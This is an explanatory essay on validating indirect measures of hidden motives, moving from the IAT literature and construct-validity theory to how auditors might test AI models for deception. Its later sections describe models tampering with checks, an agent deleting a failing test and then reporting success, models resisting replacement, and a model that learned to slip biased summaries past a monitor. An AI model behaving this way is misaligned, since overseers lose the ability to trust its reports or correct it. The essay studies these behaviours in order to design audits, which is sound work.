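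Agreement between two deception tests can also mislead, because more capable models may score higher on both for reasons unrelated to any motive. Suppose each test correlates .60 with general ability and the two correlate .36 with each other. Ability alone would produce that correlation (.60 × .60 = .36), so the agreement would be no evidence that the tests share anything else. If the two tests instead correlated .60 with each other, the correlation after removing the effect of ability would be (.60 − .36)/(1 − .36) = .38, and an auditor would have some reason to think that both were detecting a tendency to deceive. An auditor should therefore give the same models an ordinary ability test, and should also use at least one deception test that doesn't rely on an AI judge.

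## Testing whether a score predicts behavior

Two tests can give closely matching scores without either one predicting what people do. Psychologists have compared IAT scores with behavior in hundreds of studies, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports covering 14,900 people. IAT scores correlated .274 on average with people's behavior, judgments and physical reactions, while self-reports correlated .361. If we used each measure to guess whether a person falls in the upper or lower half on such an outcome, we would be right about 59% of the time with the IAT and 62% with self-report. Self-report predicted better in seven of the nine subject areas, including politics, shopping and drug use. But in 32 samples on how people treat or judge Black and White people, the IAT averaged .236 and self-report .117. We would expect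 this if people conceal their racial attitudes and the IAT still detects them.

### Which correlations to count

In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the studies on race and ethnicity again, adding newer ones. The outcomes ranged from body posture during a conversation to votes in a presidential election. In the Black–White studies, the average correlation between IAT scores and outcomes was .148. They concluded that the IAT was a poor predictor of every kind of outcome except brain activity, and found that it did no better than simple self-reports.

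Oswald and colleagues also doubted those self-reports. In the 2009 review, self-reports about race and other groups correlated only about .12 with the outcomes, but two other reviews of self-reported prejudice had found correlations of .24 and .26. If the self-reports in the IAT studies had predicted outcomes that well, the IAT would not have beaten them in any area. An indirect test can therefore look good just because the researchers asked poor questions, although Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes in these studies may have been unusually hard to predict with any questionnaire.

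In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) traced most of the gap between the two reviews to which correlations each one included.

| Correlations | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the 2013 review | 293 | .132 |
| Those that appear identically in both reviews | 100 | .259 |
| Those in the 2013 review that the 2009 rules would exclude | 52 | .025 |
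| The 2013 data under the 2009 rules, Black–White studies only | 131 | .204 |

The 2009 review counted a correlation only if theory or the study's authors gave a reason to expect one, while the 2013 review counted any correlation with an outcome that arguably measured discrimination. The correlations added in 2013 included 33 between race IAT scores and how people treated or judged White people, and those 33 averaged −.02.

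Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek consider both rules justifiable, but they concede that there was no strong theoretical reason to expect a correlation of zero, because a race IAT score depends as much on feelings about White people as on feelings about Black people. The broader rule is therefore safer. If reviewers count only the correlations that researchers expected, a researcher can exclude a failure by saying afterward that she never expected a correlation.

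Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) compared how well four indirect tests predicted 250 outcomes, using data from more than 100,000 people. The best predictor was the single-category IAT, in which people sort only one group, such as Black people, with good and bad words. Feelings about the majority group may just add noise to a score. But all 250 outcomes were self-reports, and Epifania and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier comparison in which the standard IAT predicted better.

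Both sides also had outside interests. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, and three of the 2013 authors consulted for a company that offers services related to legal uses of research on prejudice.

### Small effects on many people

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued that even a correlation of .148 matters when it applies to many people. As an example, they assumed this correlation between New York police officers' IAT scores and how much more often each officer stopped Black people than White people. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it, the gap between Black and White stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

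Small effects can also add up over one person's life. Suppose members of one group have a 99% chance of a fair result each time someone evaluates them, and members of another group have a 98% chance. After 25 evaluations, 78% of the first group (.99²⁵) and 60% of the second (.98²⁵) will have had no unfair result. The correlation between group and result at any single evaluation is only .041.

The second argument correctly shows that a slight difference in treatment can do great harm, but this holds whether or not the IAT or any other test can predict who will cause it. The police example does depend on the IAT, and on the assumption that lowering officers' scores would change how they behave. Its figure for how much officers differ is also taken from differences between precincts. In *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues replied that such thought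 experiments rest on untested assumptions. On his blog, Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack similarly objects to inferring an effect from a correlation.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek compare their case to a trial in which aspirin reduced heart attacks from 2.16% to 1.27% of male doctors, a correlation of just .035. But the researchers in that trial knew that aspirin had caused the difference because they had randomly chosen which doctors received it, whereas people's attitudes aren't assigned at random.

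Both sides agree that the IAT is unreliable for judging individuals. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek warn that using it to identify people likely to discriminate risks many errors, because a person's score changes from one test to the next and predicts behavior only weakly.

### More studies and lower correlations

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), including Greenwald and Banaji, combined 217 reports on 36,071 people in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*. The standard IAT correlated .10 on average with behavior toward social groups, equivalent to placing 53% of people correctly. After the researchers adjusted for measurement error, indirect measures and self-reports each improved predictions slightly over the other alone, with standardized weights of .14 and .11. These weights are uncertain because the researchers had reliability figures for only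 20% of the indirect measures and 33% of the self-reports, and had to estimate the rest.

The results behind this average varied widely. Thirteen studies had several good features, including a standard IAT, a close match between the test and the behavior, and a measure of behavior that compared two groups. Their correlations averaged .37, while those of six studies without these features averaged .02. The researchers chose these features using the same collection of studies, so the .37 needs to be confirmed in new ones.

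The median study had 40 participants. If the true correlation is .10, studies of that size will mostly give results between about −.2 and .4, and a researcher would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Kurdi and colleagues say many of the studies should never have been undertaken. But they found no sign that researchers had hidden failures, and the unpublished studies had slightly higher correlations than the published ones.

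### Changing the score

If an attitude that the IAT measures causes discrimination, changing that attitude should change behavior. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change scores on indirect tests. Many of the procedures changed scores, though usually by less than .30 standard deviations. Most of the studies measured the change within a single session.

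The procedures generally had trivial effects on behavior, and the effects that did occur did not seem to come from the change in scores. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behavior by .39 standard deviations but had no clear effect on scores. Procedures that directly weakened an association lowered scores by .23 standard deviations and changed behavior by about .10. Across 63 samples with the necessary data, the researchers found no evidence that changes in scores had led to changes in behavior.

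Forscher and colleagues caution that poor measurement may have hidden a real effect, and some arithmetic supports them. If the .10 correlation between scores and behavior were entirely causal, lowering scores by .23 standard deviations would change behavior by only .023 standard deviations (.23 × .10). An experiment would need about 30,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. The studies therefore can't rule out a weak causal link, but they are a good reason not to treat a lower IAT score as evidence that a training course has reduced discrimination.

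### An adversarial collaboration

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes and discriminatory outcomes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree about a question design and run a study together. The sample was 2,114 White Americans. The 13 authors included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the critical 2013 review, and Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the favorable 2009 review.

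The study used four indirect measures: the IAT, the single-category IAT, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure. It also used four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that gave people a chance to discriminate, for example when trusting a partner with money. Its statistical model estimated what the four measures of each kind had in common and treated the rest as error. The study then repeated the analysis under many combinations of reasonable analytic choices, a method called multiverse analysis.

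The self-reports explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about a further 2.5%. If the 45% is what the self-reports explain on their own, they would put 73.4% of people on the correct side of the median for discrimination, and adding the indirect measures would raise this to 74.2%.

Even these figures are higher than a tester could achieve in practice. They describe an estimated tendency to discriminate across all four tasks, with measurement error removed. The tasks themselves were not very reliable. The race IAT's ordinary scores correlated .03, .14, .05 and .11 with the four tasks. The highest correlation, .14, corresponds to less than 55% correct placements.

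The 45% may also make self-reports look more predictive than they are. Kurdi and colleagues note that self-reports often resemble the measures of behavior they are meant to predict, which raises the correlation. They also found that self-reports predict better when people can control the behavior and know that the study is about discrimination. Those conditions are less likely to hold for a manager making a hurried decision than for a volunteer in a laboratory. Similarly, Axt and colleagues found some evidence that the indirect measures predicted better among people with less mental self-control and people less motivated to control prejudice. The collaborators agreed that the next step is to study organizations in which people are accountable for their decisions.

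### How one cause can look like two

Two measures can each improve a prediction even if they measure the same thing. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, demonstrates this with a simulation of 1,000 people. Each person has one attitude, T, and three things depend on it:

- behavior = .33T + noise
- questionnaire score = .80T + noise
- timed test score = .50T + noise

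The noise is different in each line. The timed test measures only T, and does so less well than the questionnaire. Yet when Feraco used both scores to predict behavior, the questionnaire had a standardized weight of .191 and the timed test .101, both statistically significant. Someone who didn't know how Feraco had made the data might conclude that people have two attitudes, each with its own influence on behavior.

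The equations explain why. They imply that behavior correlates .196 with the questionnaire and .140 with the timed test, and that the two scores correlate .279 with each other. The expected weight of the timed test is then

(.140 − .279 × .196) / (1 − .279²) = .09

Feraco's .101 differs from this only by chance. If the questionnaire measured T perfectly, it would correlate .313 with behavior and .447 with the timed test. The numerator would then be .140 − .447 × .313 = 0, and the timed test would add nothing. The timed test has a weight in the simulation only because the questionnaire measures T with some error and the timed test picks up a little of what the questionnaire misses.

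The timed test does improve prediction, raising the variance explained from about 3.8% to 4.6%, and someone who only wants better predictions could reasonably use it. But a second questionnaire as good as the first would raise the variance explained to 5.5%, so asking more questions would help about twice as much. Treating the improvement as evidence of a second attitude is a mistake, and large samples make it more likely, because a weight of .09 is usually statistically significant with 1,000 people but not with 100.

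Researchers can reduce the problem with statistical models that allow for measurement error, as Axt, Buttrick and Feng recommend. They cite an earlier analysis of 250 outcomes in which these models and ordinary regression led to the same conclusion 91% of the time, so the problem doesn't overturn every claim that an indirect test adds something.

### Two reanalyses

The adversarial collaboration already used a model that allowed for measurement error, so the simulation alone doesn't refute its result. Feraco argues that the same problem can return at a higher level, because what the four indirect measures share and what the four self-reports share may each be an imperfect sign of a general racial attitude. When he added a general attitude to the model, it predicted discrimination with a weight of .15. The part specific to self-report had a weight of .60, and the part specific to the indirect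 measures had a weight of .09, which was not statistically significant.

These estimates are weaker evidence than they seem. As printed, the part of Feraco's model that connects attitudes to discrimination has eight unknown quantities but only six variances and covariances to estimate them from, so many sets of weights would fit the data equally well. His model's good fit also can't show that it is better than the original. His reanalysis shows that the result may depend on how researchers treat the shared variance, but it doesn't show that the indirect measures add nothing.

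In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, Schimmack points out that the "implicit attitude" in the published model is mostly what the two IATs share. Evaluative priming shares less than 1% of its variance with it, and affect misattribution shares about 6%. The two IATs have almost the same procedure, so some of their agreement may be method variance. The model allows two of the self-report measures to share something besides the attitude, but not the two IATs.

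The published model puts the correlation between implicit and self-reported attitudes at .41, low enough to suggest that the two are distinct. Schimmack found that a model with a single attitude behind all 12 measures fitted the data very well once he let three pairs of similar measures correlate beyond what that attitude explained. He chose those pairs partly by checking where the simpler model fitted badly, which makes the good fit less impressive. In another version, he assumed that the IAT and affect misattribution were equally valid, and the correlation rose to .74, with a plausible range of .56 to .92. That range stays below 1, so even this version favored two closely related attitudes over a single one.

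In *Willful Incompetence*, Schimmack notes that if the IAT measured racial bias much better than affect misattribution did, it should also predict discrimination better. The raw correlations support his assumption that the two measures are equally valid. Affect misattribution correlated .06, .19, .04 and .12 with the four tasks, slightly higher on average than the IAT.

In *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?*, Michelangelo Vianello (one of the collaborators) and Bar-Anan responded to an earlier reanalysis by Schimmack, which used different data. They showed that other choices, based on theory, led to different conclusions, and argued that his reanalysis was therefore not enough to cast doubt on the IAT. But the same reasoning weakens their own conclusions, which also change with reasonable choices. Multiverse analysis helps only if it includes the disputed choice.

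A better solution is to collect data with four indirect tests whose procedures differ substantially, so that no two of them could dominate the result. The dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to use the IAT, because the published correlations with behavior are small however researchers model the underlying attitudes.

### What an audit score has to add

Suppose an auditor has an indirect test meant to detect whether a coding model is motivated to pass automatic checks by any means. The outcome to predict is what the model does when deployed to real users. The test is worth using if it improves on the prediction the auditor could already make by asking the model and running ordinary behavioral tests.

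The auditor should record the scores and her predictions before the models' release. She should say which models will tamper with checks most often and what the scores should not predict, such as how often a model makes honest mistakes. After the release, people who haven't seen the scores should read a random sample of the models' work and count the cases of tampering.

That count may be very noisy. If one model tampers in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and another in 15, a sample of 10,000 tasks from each will often put them in the wrong order or show no difference. The auditor would need several times as many tasks before she could attribute a low correlation to her test rather than to noise.

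The auditor also needs to compare the indirect test with strong competitors, because adding it to a weak test can improve predictions even if it measures nothing new. Suppose that a single tendency to cheat explains 25% of the variance in behavior between models in deployment. An ordinary behavioral test measures this tendency with five scenarios that correlate .23 with one another, as Hartshorne and May's honesty tests did. The indirect test measures only the same tendency, with a reliability of .20. Adding it would still raise the variance explained by about 0.9 percentage points. If the ordinary test had 25 scenarios, the gain would be less than 0.1 percentage points.

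The auditor can check what the indirect test adds by putting more scenarios in the ordinary behavioral test and seeing how much the indirect test still improves the prediction. If the improvement almost disappears, the indirect test was only making up for a short behavioral test, and she could replace it with more scenarios. If the improvement remains, the indirect test is probably measuring something that the scenarios miss.

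Finding enough models is a harder problem. The auditor would need about 165 to have an 80% chance of detecting a score that explains an extra 2.5% of the variance on top of 45%, as in the adversarial collaboration. Ten versions of one model would count as fewer than ten models because they share most of their training. She could instead score each model separately on different kinds of work, such as fixing bugs and analyzing data, and check whether it tampers more on the kinds where it scores higher. This would give her many more comparisons, but it would mainly show where a given model is likely to cheat, and she would still know little about which model to trust.

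Experiments are easier with models than with people. A developer can train a copy of a model until its score on the indirect test falls, then give the copy and the original the same tasks. The developer can run each one 30,000 times and so could detect an effect too small for any of the studies Forscher and colleagues reviewed to detect. If the copy scores lower but tampers as often as the original, the developer has trained it to do well on the test.

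Small differences matter for AI models as they do for police departments. Over ten million tasks, a model that tampers in 0.2% of them does so 20,000 times, compared with 10,000 times for a model that tampers in 0.1%. Such differences justify measuring the rate of tampering precisely, but they don't make a score that correlates .10 with that rate any better at identifying the worse model.

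## Validating a measure when the true motive is unknown

A score can predict behavior without measuring a motive. A tester can't check the score against the motive itself, which she can't observe. She built an indirect test because she didn't trust what respondents said about their motives, so their answers can't confirm or refute it. She could interpret agreement with self-report as evidence that the test works, and disagreement as evidence that it has found what people were hiding.

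Schimmack's *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019) traces this problem back to the 1998 article that introduced the IAT. In an experiment on race with 26 people, IAT scores correlated only weakly with self-reported attitudes. The researchers accepted that this was not evidence of convergent validity, but argued that it didn't weaken the case for the test, because implicit and explicit attitudes need not be related. Yet in 2003 Greenwald and colleagues chose new scoring rules partly because those rules raised the correlation with self-report.

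The two positions are compatible if people have two attitudes that are related but distinct. Researchers then have to predict how strong the correlation should be, since otherwise any result would fit that account. Schimmack adds that a study with only one indirect test can't distinguish a separate attitude from a poor test, because both would produce a low correlation.

### A network of predictions

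*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) offered a way to validate a test without a trustworthy criterion. The tester writes down a theory that links the construct to observable things, then checks as many of the links as possible. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, meaning a system of connected laws.

In their invented example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends and how badly an electric shock disrupts their thinking. If it measures ambition, the scores should correlate with the students' career aims. The correlations are .45 for tenseness, .55 for the shock and close to zero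 for career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret because the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to revise the test or the theory, but required fresh data for the new version. They said nobody should use the test to make final decisions about people until the predictions succeed.

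A new measure can be checked at first against a poor criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took an interest in the mercury column because it roughly agreed with those judgments. It proved to be the better measure, since different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material always melted at nearly the same point. An auditor could likewise start with experts' rough judgments of which models are deceptive and end up with a test that she trusts more than the experts. But she would need evidence like the consistent melting points to justify that trust. Just siding with the test whenever the experts contradict it would not show that the test is better.

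Suppose an audit tests for a motive to avoid being replaced. The auditor could predict that high-scoring models will interfere more often with plans to replace them, in both coding and bookkeeping tasks, but no more often with plans to replace another model. She could also predict that scores won't correlate with general ability or answer length. The prediction about other models is especially useful because a model that interferes with every plan could satisfy the rest.

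### Whether the motive exists and causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition that is harder to satisfy. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They argued that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, notes that we may be confident an attribute exists but unsure whether it affects the measuring device.

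Suppose that larger models try harder to avoid replacement and also write longer answers, and that a test's scores depend only on length. The scores would correlate with sabotage and might satisfy much of an auditor's network. The test would still be invalid by the causal definition, because changing only the motive wouldn't change the score. An auditor who followed Cronbach and Meehl would discover this only if she thought to check length. If she followed Borsboom and colleagues instead, she would try to change the motive in a copy of the model, keep its size the same, and check whether the score changed. She would then look for the steps between the motive and the answer, perhaps in the model's internal activity. Psychologists can rarely change a person's motive in this way or trace the steps from it to an answer.

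The causal definition sets no minimum effect size, though. A test can be valid but nearly useless if the motive causes only 1% of the variation in its scores.

It may also be hard to show that a model's motive exists. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, but the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a separate search of the possible moves. A model's efforts to avoid replacement could be like this. A score based on its past conduct might then predict its future conduct without measuring any single thing inside it.

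### Known groups

A tester who doesn't know any individual's attitude may still know that two groups differ. Thurstone and Chave checked their scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. Cronbach and Meehl thought that finding no difference would have seriously challenged the scale. But they would also have distrusted a perfect separation. Some members dislike the church and some people who stay at home are fond of it, so a scale that put everyone in the right group would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitude.

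Bar-Anan and Nosek compared Black and White participants' scores on their race tests. On the IAT, the gap was 1.12 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen White participant would score as more pro-White than a randomly chosen Black participant about 79% of the time. On the affect misattribution test, the gap was 0.39, which corresponds to 61%. The IAT is much better by this standard, but affect misattribution had the higher average correlation with direct questions about race, at .31 compared with .27. The IAT may separate the groups well because it names them on the screen, which could make participants' own race affect their scores more.

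A test can also separate two groups without detecting differences between people in the same group. If scores depended only on group membership and chance, the groups could still show a gap of 1.12, but the test would be useless for comparing one White participant with another.

Using several groups helps if they have little in common. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale that psychologists built from the answers of patients diagnosed as psychopathic to the MMPI questionnaire. Professional actors, hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and high school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible also scored high on it. Few rival explanations fit all these groups. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician who knew the scale would readily guess these results, but this is reassuring only if the clinicians guess before seeing the results.

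Auditors could use models with different records of cheating as their known groups. In Gray Swan's comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. But these models come from different companies and differ in other ways, such as style and ability, so a test that only detected whether a model was Google's would also separate them. It would be better to compare Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model that cheated much less, and better still to use several such pairs, each from a different company.

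### Estimating validity from three measures

Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to state as definitely as possible how much a score reflects the construct, even if they could only set upper and lower limits. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed this advice. A tester with three measures of the same construct can try to estimate how much each one reflects it without knowing anyone's true value.

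Suppose that one cause, T, affects all three tests and that they share nothing else. Scale T and the scores to have a standard deviation of 1. Each score is then vT + noise, where v is the test's validity, meaning its correlation with T. The noise in one test is unrelated to the noise in the others, so two tests are correlated only through T, and their correlation is the product of their validities:

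r12 = v1v2, r13 = v1v3, r23 = v2v3

Multiplying r12 by r13 and dividing by r23 cancels v2 and v3, which leaves v1². So

v1 = √(r12 × r13 / r23)

These are the results for the IAT, using Bar-Anan and Nosek's correlations:

| Topic | Test 2 | Test 3 | r12 | r13 | r23 | Validity of the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Priming | Affect misattribution | .29 | .27 | .16 | .70 |
| Race | Brief IAT | Affect misattribution | .49 | .27 | .23 | .76 |
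| Race | Priming | Stated preference | .29 | .32 | .15 | .79 |
| Race | Affect misattribution | Stated preference | .27 | .32 | .35 | .50 |
| Self-esteem | Priming | Affect misattribution | .00 | .14 | .06 | No sensible answer |

A validity of .70 would mean the shared cause explains about half of the variation in IAT scores. But the estimate depends heavily on the correlation of .16 between priming and affect misattribution. That figure comes from a few hundred people, and the true value could plausibly be from about .07 to .25. At .25 the IAT's validity would be .56, and at .07 it would be 1.06, which is impossible.

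Replacing priming with the Brief IAT, a shorter version of the IAT, raises the estimate to .76. The two IATs share a procedure as well as a topic, and the formula counts everything they share as validity. If .70 were the right figure, the shared cause would produce a correlation of about .42 between them, lower than the observed .49.

For self-esteem, the formula gives the IAT a validity of 0, but a test with no validity couldn't correlate .14 with affect misattribution. Calculating the validity of affect misattribution means dividing by a correlation of .00. When correlations are this small, tiny changes in them can greatly change the answer. If the .00 were .02, the validity would be .65, and if it were .005, the validity would be 1.30.

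Three correlations are just enough to estimate three unknown validities, so they can't also be used to check the assumption of a single cause. Adding a fourth test makes a check possible. If the four tests share only one cause, r12 × r34, r13 × r24 and r14 × r23 should be equal, because each is the product of all four validities. For four measures of racial attitudes (the IAT, the Brief IAT, priming and affect misattribution), the products are .078, .067 and .059. The highest includes the correlation between the two IATs, as we'd expect if they share method variance, but differences this small could be due to chance.

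An auditor who used this method on AI models might discard the wrong test. Suppose three tests of deceptiveness each have a true validity of .50, so any two should correlate .25. If the same AI judge scores two of them, its quirks might raise their correlation to .45. The formula would then give those two an estimated validity of .67 and the independent test only .37.

Medical researchers have a similar method for tests that give a yes or a no. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests when nobody knows which patients have the disease. Researchers give both tests to two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease. They assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests make their errors independently. Each population yields three independent figures, and researchers use the resulting six to estimate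 six unknowns: how often each test misses a case, how often each raises a false alarm, and how common the disease is in each population.

Shared errors also make this method unreliable. Suppose two tests each wrongly flag 10 of 100 honest models. If the errors were independent, we'd expect both tests to flag the same model in only about one case. If the same harmless habit triggers both tests, they could flag the same ten models, and the auditor would probably conclude that most of the ten are deceptive.

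### One attitude or two

If people have a single attitude to race, the IAT's estimated validity should be about the same whichever other tests are used with it. In the table, it is .50 or .79 when one of the other measures is a stated preference. Chance and shared procedures could both contribute to the difference, so we can't tell from these figures whether indirect tests measure a separate "implicit" attitude.

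Researchers have used larger statistical models to study this question and still disagree. In 2018 Bar-Anan and Vianello analyzed direct and indirect measures of race, politics and self-esteem, and concluded that implicit and explicit attitudes are separate. Schimmack reanalyzed the data one topic at a time, comparing a model with two attitudes to a model with one attitude and a "method factor" representing whatever the IAT and closely related measures share beyond that attitude. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the two-attitude and one-attitude models scored .975 and .973 respectively for race, .991 and .993 for politics, and .950 and .938 for self-esteem.

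The models fit almost equally well because both include something that the IAT-like tests share with one another but not fully with self-report. This shared component could be an implicit attitude or method variance. Schimmack's best argument for method variance, which he also makes about the adversarial collaboration, is that tests with other procedures hardly detect the component. For race, priming was only weakly related to it, and affect misattribution had no significant relationship with it.

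Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, compares his estimates with those from his reproduction of a later model by Vianello and Bar-Anan. Both models use the same data. The estimates are standardized weights, which indicate how strongly each attitude predicts an outcome when the model includes both attitudes.

| Outcome | Explicit, Vianello and Bar-Anan | Implicit, Vianello and Bar-Anan | Explicit, Schimmack | Implicit, Schimmack |
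|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with Black people | −.24 | −.12 | −.49 | .09 |
| Intended vote | .56 | .16 | .88 | −.17 |
| Past vote | .10 | .66 | .71 | .11 |

None of the implicit weights in Schimmack's model is statistically significant, while two of the three in Vianello and Bar-Anan's model are. The results for past votes are almost reversed. One reason is that implicit and explicit political attitudes correlate about .9 in Vianello and Bar-Anan's model. When two predictors correlate .9, the standard errors of their weights are 1/√(1 − .9²) = 2.3 times as large as when they are unrelated, so it is very hard to separate their effects. Schimmack reasonably doubts that an implicit attitude could add much when it overlaps so heavily with the explicit one.

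But Schimmack's own model has awkward results. If the method factor reflected a general skill at the IAT, people who scored high on it for one topic should tend to score high for the others. Instead, the factor for self-esteem correlated .4 with the factor for race and −.3 with the factor for politics. His one-attitude model also implies that only 12% of the variation in the most widely used self-esteem questionnaire reflects self-esteem, which he finds surprising.

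Even long-term data may not show whether an indirect test measures a hidden attitude. Schimmack cites a study in which more than 3,000 medical students took a race IAT three times over six years. Their IAT scores correlated .37 to .40 between sittings, but only .17 to .20 with their stated feelings. Schimmack attributes the difference to method variance, which is variation produced by the test itself, but a lasting attitude that people don't report would produce it too.

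Kurdi and two colleagues replied that Schimmack's findings were compatible with how many researchers already think about implicit evaluation. If that means direct and indirect tests measure the same attitude, a tester has less reason to use the IAT instead of asking people directly. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a test, and two models that fit about equally well aren't enough evidence that the IAT measures a separate implicit attitude.

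### Why deceptive answers are hard to label

Labeling a model's answer as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Strategic deception means trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome, and Smith and colleagues argue that labeling an answer this way also requires knowing what the model wants.

Behavior that looks strategic may be a habit. A dog might whine at the door because it expects its owner to think it needs the toilet, or only because whining has led to play in the garden before. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is obviously skeptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues describe a similar puzzle with a model that summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality.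 The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect that it did so out of habit, without planning to fool anyone, but say this needs further investigation.

An auditor could test this by telling the model that nobody will penalize it for mentioning nationality. A model that had been planning around the monitor should start mentioning nationality openly, while a model acting out of habit should keep writing critical summaries.

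Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, then assured the president that everything was secure. MASK would label the answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the model may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive the reader.

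A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. When they gave it a character from MASK and later told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself correctly. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect either, which is evidence that it wasn't only obeying instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini probably believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was false but honest. However, a model determined to lie would also keep claiming to be Qwen.

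Sometimes a model's own explanation is evidence about its motive. In another test, a user asked a question about modifying a virus, said that the correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted the user to believe the wrong answer wouldn't normally reveal this. Smith and colleagues think that Gemma was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction, though it may have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to hide it.

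We can often work out what an animal believes because we can assume it wants food or safety. We may know neither a model's aims nor its beliefs, so many combinations of the two can explain the same answer. Kretschmar and colleagues, whose work Smith and colleagues discuss, make the task easier by looking for lies of any kind. A tester then doesn't need to know the model's aim, but she still needs to know what it believes.

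The history of the thermometer suggests that the labels don't have to be certain at first. A detector that works on several sets of doubtful examples, each doubtful for a different reason, is better supported than one that works on a single set. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also catch strategic deception, but object that nobody can currently test whether it does. They see more promise in studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

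Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports that every test passed. The log shows what it did, so an honest mistake is less likely, but the agent may just have a habit of ending with good news. The auditor could repeat the task many times and tell the agent in half of the runs that the user will read the log. If the agent reports the deletion only in those runs, it is probably considering what the user will find out. If it gives the same false report in all the runs, the auditor can't be sure that this is a habit, because the agent may not have believed that the user would read the log.

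## Making cases in which the motive is known

A tester who can't observe motives can sometimes create one and check whether her test detects it. Psychologists began doing this in the late 1940s by testing people who had gone without food. AI researchers can train a goal into a model. Either way, the tester knows which motive she created, but she still has to argue that her test will work in other cases.

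### What hungry people wrote

As a young man, the psychologist David McClelland noticed that the values people professed in church on Sundays were very different from how they behaved during the week, so he wanted to measure people's needs without asking about them. He and his student John Atkinson started with hunger (Schultheiss and Brunstein, 2010, *Introduction*). They asked people to write stories about pictures that suggested food. People who had fasted for 16 hours wrote about getting food and going without it, while people who had just eaten breakfast did not.

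McClelland and Atkinson then turned to the need for achievement. An experimenter can arouse this need by timing people openly and walking around the room as if noting how well they are doing. The researchers based scoring rules on the themes that such experiments brought out. To measure someone's lasting need for achievement, a scorer counts these themes in stories the person writes under neutral conditions. Psychologists later made similar rules for the needs for power and friendship, and now call the test the picture story exercise.

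These rules have a better foundation than most inkblot scoring, because the researchers knew who was hungry before they read the stories. But the experiments show only that a temporary state changes what people write. The test assumes that people who write about the same themes without being put in that state have a lasting motive, but a chef may write about food without being hungry. Critics describe a "Walter Mitty" effect, named after a fictional daydreamer, in which people write about success because they fantasize about it. So the researchers still had to show that the scores predict what people do.

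### Two motives with the same name

Story scores barely correlate with what people say about their own motives. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples totaling 6,151 people. The average corrected correlation was .13 overall, .14 for achievement, .12 for friendship and .04 for power.

McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued in 1989 that stories and questionnaires measure different motives. In their theory, stories reveal implicit motives, which respond to features of the activity itself, such as its difficulty, and show in what people do over the years when nobody is directing them. Questionnaires reveal the motives people attribute to themselves. These respond to social pressure, such as an experimenter's instructions, and show in specific situations with clear demands.

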